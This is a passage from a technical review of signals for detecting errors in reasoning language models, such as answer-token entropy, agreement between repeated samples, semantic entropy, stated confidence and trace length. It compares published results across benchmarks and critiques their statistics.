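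Much of the remaining variation in answer probability therefore reflected how explicitly the reasoning had stated the answer. Even among wrong answers, confidence rose with how often the reasoning mentioned the answer. The test is less clear for mathematics, where masking random tokens badly damaged the ranking, perhaps because it removed steps the answer depended on.

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a similar drop for the same two models. Answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.899 for the Instruct model and 0.492 for the Thinking model on the same data. In pooled data, entropy over the Thinking model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.786, while answer entropy was below chance.

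### Testing whether reasoning reverses the signal

Althoubi makes the stronger claim that, in text models, reasoning can turn answer log probability from a sign of correctness into a sign of error. The comparison uses Qwen3 models, which can answer with reasoning on or off, so the weights stay fixed. Althoubi fitted a linear formula that predicts correctness from six signals: a probe of the model's internal activations, answer-token entropy, answer log probability, trace length, agreement and the number of hedging words. Each coefficient shows how the prediction changes when one signal rises and the other five stay the same.

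The table gives the coefficient of answer log probability for each model. The last column gives the AUROC of negated answer-token entropy, a closely related measure, when used alone and averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Coefficient of answer log probability | AUROC of answer-token entropy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | −0.176 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | +0.129 | 0.580 |
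| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | −0.379 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | −0.080 | 0.517 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B (reasoning) | −0.101 | 0.621 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B (reasoning) | −0.249 | 0.598 |
| Gemma-3-12B (no reasoning) | +0.298 | 0.453 |
| Gemma-3-27B (no reasoning) | +0.211 | 0.458 |

The coefficient's sign reverses between modes for Qwen3-8B but is negative in both modes for Qwen3-32B, and Althoubi limits the claim of a reversal to the smaller model. The coefficient is negative for all four reasoning models and for one of the four configurations without reasoning. If reasoning made no difference and the five negative signs fell at random among the eight configurations, all four reasoning models would have negative coefficients about 7 percent of the time.

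A negative coefficient doesn't mean that the signal alone ranks wrong answers above right ones. With just two standardized signals, a least-squares fit gives answer log probability the coefficient

β = (r_LC − r_LA · r_AC) / (1 − r_LA²)

where r_LC is its correlation with correctness, r_AC is agreement's correlation with correctness, and r_LA is the correlation between the two signals. Suppose r_LC is 0.2 and r_AC is 0.6. If r_LA is 0.2, the coefficient is +0.08. If r_LA rises to 0.5, the coefficient becomes −0.13, although answer log probability is exactly as good a predictor as before. Reasoning could therefore reverse the sign just by making the signals overlap more.

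The formula includes both answer log probability and answer-token entropy, which measure nearly the same thing. This overlap is a serious concern because small changes in the data can shift weight from one predictor to the other.

The coefficients also have no confidence intervals, and the one for Qwen3-8B with reasoning is based on few errors. Althoubi fitted the formula on eight responses to each MATH500 problem. With reasoning on, about 170 of the 4,000 responses were wrong, and only 25 problems had two or more wrong responses. With reasoning off, about 620 were wrong, and 117 problems had two or more.

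Althoubi doesn't report the AUROC of answer log probability alone, which would settle the question. The paper does report that, with reasoning on, the AUROC of a log-probability signal was lower on MATH500 than on the other four benchmarks combined, by 0.141 for Qwen3-8B and 0.146 for Qwen3-32B. With reasoning off, the AUROC was almost the same on MATH500 as on the other four. The negative coefficients for the Qwen3 reasoning modes therefore come from a benchmark on which the signal was unusually weak, and the sign might differ on other benchmarks.

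Answer-token entropy doesn't support a reversal in Qwen3. On MATH500, its AUROC was between 0.586 and 0.618 for both Qwen3 models in both modes, so lower entropy went with correct answers even with reasoning on. In the Gemma models, which have positive coefficients for log probability, lower entropy went with wrong answers. The log probability coefficients are therefore a poor guide to how entropy, a similar but not identical signal, behaves when used alone.

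### Results that change with the benchmark

How well answer-token entropy detects errors depends on the benchmark. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, Althoubi found an AUROC of 0.803 on competition problems from AIME but only 0.389 on MATH500. The MATH500 result is worse than chance, so a developer would have to reverse the signal for it to be useful there.

Missing answers may explain part of the difference. On AIME, about 35 percent of this model's wrong responses contained no answer the grading program could extract, mostly because the model had run out of tokens, compared with about 7 percent on MATH500. If the software gave such responses a low score by default, the AIME result would partly measure whether the model finished. The MATH500 figure also depends on only about 150 wrong responses out of 4,000.

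Instability also occurs without reasoning training, as in the Gemma models, which were below chance on average. Entropy over the eight sampled answers was far steadier, with average AUROCs between 0.828 and 0.879 for all eight configurations.

### Why answer tokens can still rank best within a question

Zhou and colleagues reached a more favorable result when they compared the reasoning, the summary after it, and the answer tokens within the same traces. The answer tokens had the highest within-question AUROC in four of the five models, and the summary had the highest in the fifth, Gemma 4-E4B. The reasoning or the summary was better than the answer tokens for comparing questions by difficulty in every model.

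The average within-question AUROC was 0.633 for answer tokens, only slightly higher than the 0.615 for the full trace. A ranking this weak is compatible with saturation because it can exist even if nearly all the probabilities are above 0.99.

The choice of score may also help. Zhou and colleagues used the logit gap, which can keep growing even when the top probability is almost 1. They didn't repeat the comparison of trace parts with log probability or entropy, so it is unclear whether those scores would show the same advantage.

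The score can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's margin is also a difference in log probabilities and showed no detectable difference within questions. But Bahuguna tested only whether the margin exceeded 10 nats, in one model without reasoning training and on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond. Zhou and colleagues' full-trace logit gap also had its lowest within-question AUROC on that benchmark, at 0.583, compared with 0.624 and 0.637 on the two AIME sets.

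Althoubi's negative coefficients don't contradict the result either. They measure what answer log probability adds among responses with similar agreement, length and other signals, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared responses to the same question using one signal at a time. Althoubi has released all the signal values for 74,944 responses, so anyone can calculate the within-question AUROC of answer log probability, with reasoning on and off, without running a model.

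## Agreement between repeated samples

The probability of an answer token depends on the trace the model happened to write. Asking the same question several times shows how much the answer changes from one trace to another. Agreement between samples often detects errors better than token scores do. But it fails when a model repeats the same mistake, and reasoning seems to make a model's mistakes more alike.

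### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method that gave self-consistency its name. They prompt a model to reason step by step, sample several traces, and return the most common final answer:

vote = argmaxₐ Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer in sample i, and the sum counts the samples that gave answer a. On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's 2022 model PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more samples agreed, so they suggested using low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure.

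Both uses assume that incorrect traces should reach different answers, because there are many ways to make a mistake, while correct traces all reach the same one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each gets 10 percent, and a large vote returns the correct answer with an agreement of 0.4. If its errors all give the same wrong answer, the vote returns that answer with an agreement of 0.6. Individual samples are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the vote is wrong and the higher agreement makes the model look more confident.

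Agreement gives one number per question, so nearly all the AUROCs below measure how well it separates questions, not attempts at the same question.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters but not for sentences. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities in each group, and computes the entropy over the groups.

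*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If four samples read "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris" and "Lyon", the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 nats when every wording counts as a separate answer, and 0.56 nats when the first three are grouped. This calculation uses only counts, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well as using probabilities. When answers are numbers or option letters, the count-based version is the same as answer entropy.

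Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question. An entropy that ignores meaning averaged 0.691. None of the models had reasoning training.

The grouping step also introduces errors. In one example, two samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and a third gave only the year. Because the year alone doesn't entail the full date, the method put the answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human's. Two entailment methods and one based on text embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

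Semantic entropy also detects errors only when the wrong answers differ between samples. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they warn that it doesn't help with systematic errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats in every sample stay equally common or become more common as models get larger.

### Whether wrong answers scatter when a model reasons

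Althoubi tested the assumption directly, using the same eight configurations as for the answer-token scores. The main comparison is between Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, at 8B and 32B, because keeping the weights fixed isolates the effect of reasoning. Each configuration answered each of 1,171 problems eight times at a temperature of 0.6, producing the 74,944 responses mentioned earlier.

The Qwen3 models still wrote 1,405 tokens per response on average with reasoning off, compared with 6,324 with it on, so the experiment mostly compares short solutions with long ones.

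The main measure is the collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, and nₐ is the number that gave the wrong answer a. Suppose three of eight samples are correct, so n = 5. If the wrong samples split 2–2–1, the index is (2 + 2 + 0)/20 = 0.2, and the correct answer wins the vote with three samples. If they split 4–1, the index is 12/20 = 0.6, and a wrong answer wins with four.

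The table shows results with reasoning on and then off. The matched column uses only problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The last column is the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct. AMC is another high-school mathematics competition.

| Benchmark and model | Collision index, on / off | Matched problems, on / off | Mostly wrong problems, on / off |
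|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 8B | 0.509 / 0.379 | 0.457 / 0.374 | 3.4% / 11.4% |
| MATH500, 32B | 0.487 / 0.297 | 0.453 / 0.297 | 3.0% / 11.8% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.263 / 0.141 | 0.263 / 0.130 | 17.0% / 79.8% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.193 / 0.096 | 0.193 / 0.099 | 13.9% / 78.7% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.253 / 0.218 | 0.274 / 0.139 | 6.0% / 30.5% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.594 / 0.163 | too few problems | 4.8% / 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.771 / 0.650 | 0.771 / 0.642 | 33.9% / 47.0% |
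| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.744 / 0.609 | 0.746 / 0.649 | 27.3% / 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.748 / 0.601 | 0.744 / 0.620 | 15.0% / 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.771 / 0.590 | 0.766 / 0.678 | 11.4% / 18.6% |

The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, though, because both model sizes answered the same problems. The 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero in four of the ten.

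Matching matters because the model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, and the errors that remain come from harder problems. After matching, the index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124. Going by the listed values, three of the nine intervals exclude zero, although Althoubi counts four.

Althoubi also reports that the 8B model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, because the model made far more errors with reasoning off, and more errors would produce more distinct answers even if the errors were no more scattered.

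Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the increase. If a key is wrong, a better reasoner will reach the true answer more often, and the grader will count those samples as identical errors. The same happens if the grader rejects a correct answer because its format is unusual. Such mistakes are most likely to matter on MATH500, where few real errors remain. The 21 matched MATH500 problems for the 8B model are few enough to check by hand.

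The table also shows that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions often match in both modes. Wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time on GPQA-Diamond and a ninth of the time on ten-option questions, but the index is at least 0.59 on both benchmarks. On AIME, where the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, the index is at most 0.27. Agreement should therefore be better evidence of a correct answer on AIME than on a multiple-choice test.

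### Why raw voting gains mislead

If reasoning makes errors coincide, voting should help reasoning models less. It appears to help them less on MATH500, where going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points in the four reasoning configurations and 3.5 points in the four without reasoning.

But the reasoning configurations had much less room to improve. Voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8 to 96.4 percent with reasoning on, removing 31 percent of its error, and from 84.4 to 89.4 percent with reasoning off, removing 32 percent. On average, voting removed 25 percent of the error in both the four reasoning configurations and the four non-reasoning ones. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16 percent with reasoning and 9 percent without.

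Althoubi attributes this to a second effect that counteracts the first. When most samples are correct, the vote is correct however the errors are distributed, so concentrated errors matter only on problems where most samples are wrong. Averaged over the ten comparisons, such problems were 36.9 percent of the total with reasoning off and 13.6 percent with it on. Reasoning may therefore make voting less effective on the problems where voting could change the outcome, while also leaving fewer of those problems.

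The first half of this explanation is less certain. Among problems with one to three correct samples out of eight, the vote was correct 9.8 percent of the time in reasoning configurations and 14.4 percent in the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.10), because each reasoning configuration had only 47 to 107 such problems.

### Agreement's AUROC with reasoning on and off

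Agreement was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's experiment. Its AUROC was usually lower with reasoning on:

| Data | 8B, on | 8B, off | 32B, on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Other four benchmarks, pooled | 0.805 | 0.869 | 0.830 | 0.893 |
| GPQA-Diamond alone | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| MMLU-Pro alone | 0.723 | 0.852 | 0.771 | 0.868 |

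The second row probably exaggerates the difference, because it pools two benchmarks. With reasoning off, the 8B model got 19 percent of AIME samples and 76 percent of MMLU-Pro samples right. With reasoning on, it got 72 and 83 percent. Pooling favors the mode without reasoning because the accuracy gap is larger there, so a signal that separates AIME from MMLU-Pro samples also does more to separate wrong answers from right ones.

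Reasoning left the AUROC almost unchanged on GPQA-Diamond but lowered it substantially on MMLU-Pro, where the 95 percent intervals for the 8B model don't overlap. The collision index rose by similar amounts on both, so more concentrated errors don't always mean a weaker signal. Correct answers can also become more consistent, which would offset the effect of more concentrated errors.

Answer entropy performed about as well as agreement, with an AUROC of at least 0.599 on every benchmark. Althoubi's six-signal formula did no better than agreement alone on the four benchmarks it wasn't fitted on, where its average AUROC was 0.0003 lower.

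### High agreement on wrong answers

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that high-agreement answers are safe to accept. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often such answers are wrong. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course sampled three sizes of GPT-4.1 a total of 265,000 times, with 50 samples for each question they ran. This table shows the results on GPQA-Diamond, with the last column calculated from the others.

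| Model | Average agreement | Majority wrong | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong at 0.8 or more | Wrong below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

The full GPT-4.1's repeated samples agreed the most, but 48 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong (95 percent interval 40 to 56). Accepting only those answers would have lowered its error rate by four percentage points, from 52 to 48 percent. The same rule would have lowered GPT-4.1 mini's error rate by 12 points.

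The data have several weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 compared with 0.82) at the same accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement was a weaker signal. The 48 percent figure also comes from GPT-4.1 when it wasn't asked to reason step by step. Asking mini to do so lowered its error rate at high agreement, but Ding didn't test this on the full model.

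In the option-shuffling experiment mentioned earlier, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56 percent of the 48 questions, and mini's on 35 percent.

Ding also ran a small test on three Claude models that reason internally, with ten samples for each of the 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88 percent of the questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20 percent of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. With so few questions, these rates are rough, and Ding couldn't control the temperature.

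Asking a second model doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models make some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong. Ding estimated that chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model picked each wrong option. Flawed questions may account for some of the agreement, since four models missed the same six questions and Ding found signs that a few GPQA-Diamond items are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

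Models also repeat errors on tasks where they are usually right. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions with about 90 percent accuracy. Sixty percent of the errors had an agreement of at least 0.8 across reworded versions of the question. If nearly all the correct answers had high agreement too, about 6 percent of high-agreement answers were wrong. Agreement would then be a reasonable basis for trusting an answer on that task, even though checking it would not catch most of the errors.

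### When voting lowers accuracy

Bahuguna measured how often voting backfires, meaning that it gives a model lower expected accuracy on a question than a single sample would. On GPQA-Diamond, voting over 64 samples backfired on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B (95 percent interval 49.5 to 63.6) and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B (59.1 to 71.7). Voting still raised overall accuracy, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

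Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 45 percent of the time and two others correctly 15 percent of the time each. If the right answer wins the vote only on the first question, voting raises accuracy on that question from 45 to 100 percent and lowers it on each of the others from 15 percent to zero. Average accuracy rises from 25 to 33 percent.

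The high backfire rates mostly reflect how hard the test was for these models. When the vote uses all 64 samples, its accuracy on a question is either one or zero, so voting backfires whenever the most common answer is wrong and at least one sample is right. Qwen's most common answer was wrong on about 63 percent of questions. Its backfire rate was lower, at 56.6 percent, mostly because some of those questions had no correct samples. If a model's votes were 90 percent accurate, its backfire rate could be at most about 10 percent.

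High agreement was associated with greater accuracy for Qwen but not for Llama. Qwen's majority answer was correct on 52.5 percent of questions with agreement of at least 0.75, compared with 33.9 percent of those with agreement below 0.5. For Llama, the figures were 28.6 percent and 30.4 percent. Llama's accuracy on single samples was barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so agreement between its samples reflected little knowledge.

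### How many samples agreement needs

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how the signal improves as samples are added. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, and averaged that number over the samples that gave the majority answer. The table shows average AUROCs for predicting whether the majority answer is correct:

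| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

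Most of the improvement in agreement as an error signal came between two and five samples. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between their agreement rates on correct and wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.706 means they agreed 41 percentage points more often when the answer was correct. All the questions on which they agreed get the same score, and further samples help to separate them.

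Stated confidence can also break those ties, which may be why two samples with both signals outperformed eight samples with either one. Del and colleagues found that the two signals overlapped least with few samples, and that the combination worked about equally well over a wide range of weights.

Drawing more samples gives a more precise measure of agreement, but it can't show whether the model's most common answer is correct. If a model gives that answer 70 percent of the time, the standard error of its measured agreement is 0.16 with eight samples and 0.06 with 50. Ding used 50 samples per question and Bahuguna used 64, so noisy measurement explains little of the high-agreement error they found.

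Reasoning also makes each sample longer. At the average lengths in Althoubi's experiment, eight samples from Qwen3 used about 51,000 tokens per question with reasoning on and 11,000 with it off. Del and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in GPT-OSS-20B at equal token budgets and found that agreement was a much weaker error signal at high effort. Because longer traces mean fewer samples for the same budget, this doesn't show that each sample was less informative.

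### Semantic entropy and stated confidence at equal cost

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether a fixed number of tokens is better used for several short answers or for one longer line of reasoning. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For semantic entropy, the model wrote ten short answers without reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini grouped them by meaning. For stated confidence, the DeepSeek model reasoned once, then gave an answer and a percentage. Both methods used about 220 tokens per question on average. The table gives each method's AUROC, with the accuracy of its answers in brackets.

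| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 (39%) | 0.72 (55%) | 0.88 (37%) |
| Fact retrieval | 0.66 (51%) | 0.84 (53%) | 0.89 (47%) |
| Mathematics | 0.59 (27%) | 0.73 (56%) | 0.86 (25%) |

Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC on both factual and mathematics questions, though the difference on factual questions was small. But each AUROC measures only how well a method ranks its own answers. In mathematics, only a quarter of the short answers were correct, compared with 56 percent when the model reasoned first, and even a perfect ranking of the short answers would not make more of them correct.

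Stated confidence has an overall AUROC of 0.72, which is lower than its AUROC on either facts or mathematics alone. This can happen if the model is systematically overconfident on one kind of question, so that its percentages are not comparable between the two.

With more reasoning, stated confidence became nearly as good an error signal as semantic entropy, after about 200 tokens on factual questions and 3,500 on mathematics. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has to explore alternative answers before it can give a useful confidence, whether in separate samples or within one trace. The experiment covered only one distilled model and didn't test semantic entropy over full reasoning traces. Ten traces of 3,500 tokens would use 35,000 tokens per question, so a fair test would compare semantic entropy over those traces with stated confidence using the same number of tokens, either from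 a single, much longer trace or averaged over the same ten.

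## Trace length as a rival explanation

Wrong answers often follow longer traces, so a score that mostly measures length can appear to measure uncertainty. Length is the obvious baseline for more elaborate signals because counting tokens requires no probabilities or extra samples.

### Why long traces are often wrong

Trace length can be mistaken for uncertainty for three reasons. Hard questions take more steps, and models get more of them wrong. The total log probability of a trace falls with every token, so longer traces tend to score lower. Traces that hit the token limit are the longest, and they are usually counted as wrong.

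The third effect can be large. In Althoubi's experiment, 8 to 11 percent of AIME responses from the four reasoning configurations reached the 32,768-token limit, compared with less than 1 percent on MATH500. For Olmo-3-Think-7B on AIME, 11.4 percent of responses reached the limit and 29.2 percent were wrong. If all the truncated responses were wrong, they made up 39 percent of the errors. Length would then have an AUROC of about 0.70 even if it did not predict errors among the other responses.

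Wrong traces are longer than right ones even on the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ten times on each of 150 mathematics problems. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Part of this gap may arise because distilled models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

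### Length after reasoning training

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 with two Qwen2.5 models that had no reasoning training. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly on medicine, science and general knowledge, and stated their confidence under three different prompts. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the datasets and prompts, with shorter traces counted as more confident.

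| Model | Length | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |
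| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

Length was about as good a signal as stated confidence in the reasoning models, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. Althoubi gives the range for length in reasoning models as 0.62 to 0.79, but the range in this table is 0.62 to 0.75. The only average of 0.79 in Devic and colleagues' results is for OpenThinker2-32B with length and stated confidence combined.

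The gap doesn't seem to be mainly due to these runs' limit of only 4,096 tokens, which could favor length as an error signal in the models that write the most. In another run with a limit of 8,192 tokens, length had an average AUROC of 0.728 for OpenThinker2-32B and 0.595 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Devic and colleagues attribute much of the signal to high-entropy "forking" tokens. For each dataset, they found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, such as "maybe" and "Alternatively", and counted them in each trace. In OpenThinker2-32B, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly higher than that of trace length. In the reasoning models, the count's median rank correlation with length was well above 0.8.

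That correlation fits their explanation, but a longer trace also contains more of almost any common word. Another of their word lists worked about as well as length, and one of its six entries was "or". Counting 50 common words with low entropy would show whether the uncertainty at forking tokens matters or only how many of them there are.

They also tested two other explanations, question difficulty and a length bias in training. On 10,000 mathematics questions sorted by difficulty, length predicted correctness better than chance within each difficulty level, but the levels are broad, so questions within one can still differ in difficulty. The training bias comes from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length and so penalizes long wrong answers less. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO raised length's AUROC from 0.558 to 0.585, and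 training it with a version that removes this bias raised it to 0.591. The bias therefore isn't necessary for the gain, although both gains are smaller than the lead of either 7B reasoning model in the table.

### Strong length signals without reasoning training

Devic and colleagues conclude that length is a meaningful signal only after reasoning training, but Althoubi's results on MATH500 contradict this. Length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in the four reasoning configurations and 0.878 in the other four, and the highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. The last two columns show how much the AUROC fell from MATH500 to the other four benchmarks pooled.

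| Configuration | Length, MATH500 | Drop for length | Drop for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (no reasoning) | 0.929 | 0.220 | 0.167 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B (reasoning) | 0.897 | 0.161 | 0.100 |
| Gemma-3-12B (no reasoning) | 0.893 | 0.180 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.868 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.865 | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B (reasoning) | 0.857 | 0.079 | −0.007 |
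| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.854 | 0.127 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.838 | 0.111 | 0.114 |

Only the two Gemma models provide a direct test of the claim, because Qwen3 uses reasoning-trained weights even with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on in Qwen3 did raise the AUROC of trace length slightly, by 0.030 for the 8B model and 0.011 for the 32B model.

Althoubi suggests that the answer format explains why the two studies disagree. Trace length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where solution length varies widely, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses also limit how well any signal can do on multiple-choice tests.

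Format can't fully explain the difference, though. All of Althoubi's open-ended questions are mathematical, so the effect could come from the subject instead. Length reached an AUROC of 0.85 for OpenThinker2-32B on TriviaQA, a dataset of open-ended factual questions used by Devic and colleagues. Format also doesn't explain why reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on the same ten datasets. The two sets of results are compatible if reasoning training strengthens the length signal on factual questions, but the signal is strong on mathematics even without that training. Giving models the same mathematics problems with and without answer options would isolate the effect of format.

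Length also transferred worst to other benchmarks. Among the four signals Althoubi compared, its drop was the largest in six of the eight configurations and within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. One reason is that traces of similar length can have different accuracy on different tests. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 10,376 tokens on AMC problems and got 90 percent right. On GPQA-Diamond it averaged 9,458 tokens and got 63 percent right. A length threshold chosen on one of these tests would work badly on the other.

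Longer traces can even go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models scored modestly higher when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Graders that favor short answers

Grading errors can make length look informative when it isn't. Some automatic graders measure word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, for example, combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.5, the grader marks the second answer wrong, and a signal that flags long answers is credited with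 finding an error.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that grading errors unrelated to a signal pull its AUROC toward 0.5, whereas errors that share a bias with the signal can systematically raise or lower its AUROC. The study tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders. Counting tokens did about as well as established methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last under language-model judges, which agreed best with human annotators.

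This problem probably doesn't explain the length results in reasoning models. Devic and colleagues graded final answers with a language-model judge, and Althoubi graded them by exact match with the answer key. A final answer can be short even after a long trace. A small bias remains in Althoubi's data because the Gemma models sometimes gave a computed value instead of an option letter. Those responses counted as wrong and tended to be longer, which inflates length's AUROC on multiple-choice questions.

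### Removing length from a signal

To find out whether a signal contains more than length, researchers can residualize it, which means subtracting the part that length predicts:

1. Fit a line that predicts the signal from trace length.
2. Use the line to calculate an expected value for each trace.
3. Subtract the expected value from the actual one.
4. Calculate the AUROC of the remainder, called the residual.

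Suppose four traces contain these numbers of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". The best-fitting line predicts four per thousand tokens.

| Trace | Tokens | Hedging words | Expected | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Correct | 3,000 | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| Wrong | 6,000 | 23 | 24 | −1 |
| Wrong | 7,000 | 29 | 28 | +1 |

If we treat fewer hedging words as higher confidence, the raw count ranks every correct trace above every wrong one, for an AUROC of 1. The residual after accounting for trace length has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, so the raw count worked only because the wrong traces were longer.

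Althoubi found almost the same thing in real traces, using ranks instead of raw values so that the relationship didn't have to be linear. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the AUROC of the number of hedging words on MATH500 fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after residualizing.

As with the coefficients of answer log probability, the outcome depends on how much the two signals overlap. Length had an AUROC of 0.868 for this model, so the hedge count would drop to about chance if its rank correlation with length were 0.83, which is close to what Devic and colleagues found for forking tokens.

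Residualizing on length can also create a misleading result. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC of the hedge count from 0.467 to 0.148, which looks like a strong signal in the opposite direction. This could happen if most traces contain no hedging words. Their counts are all zero, so subtracting the count predicted from length leaves residuals that differ only by length. The longest traces then fall furthest below the prediction and appear the most confident, although in this model they are usually wrong.

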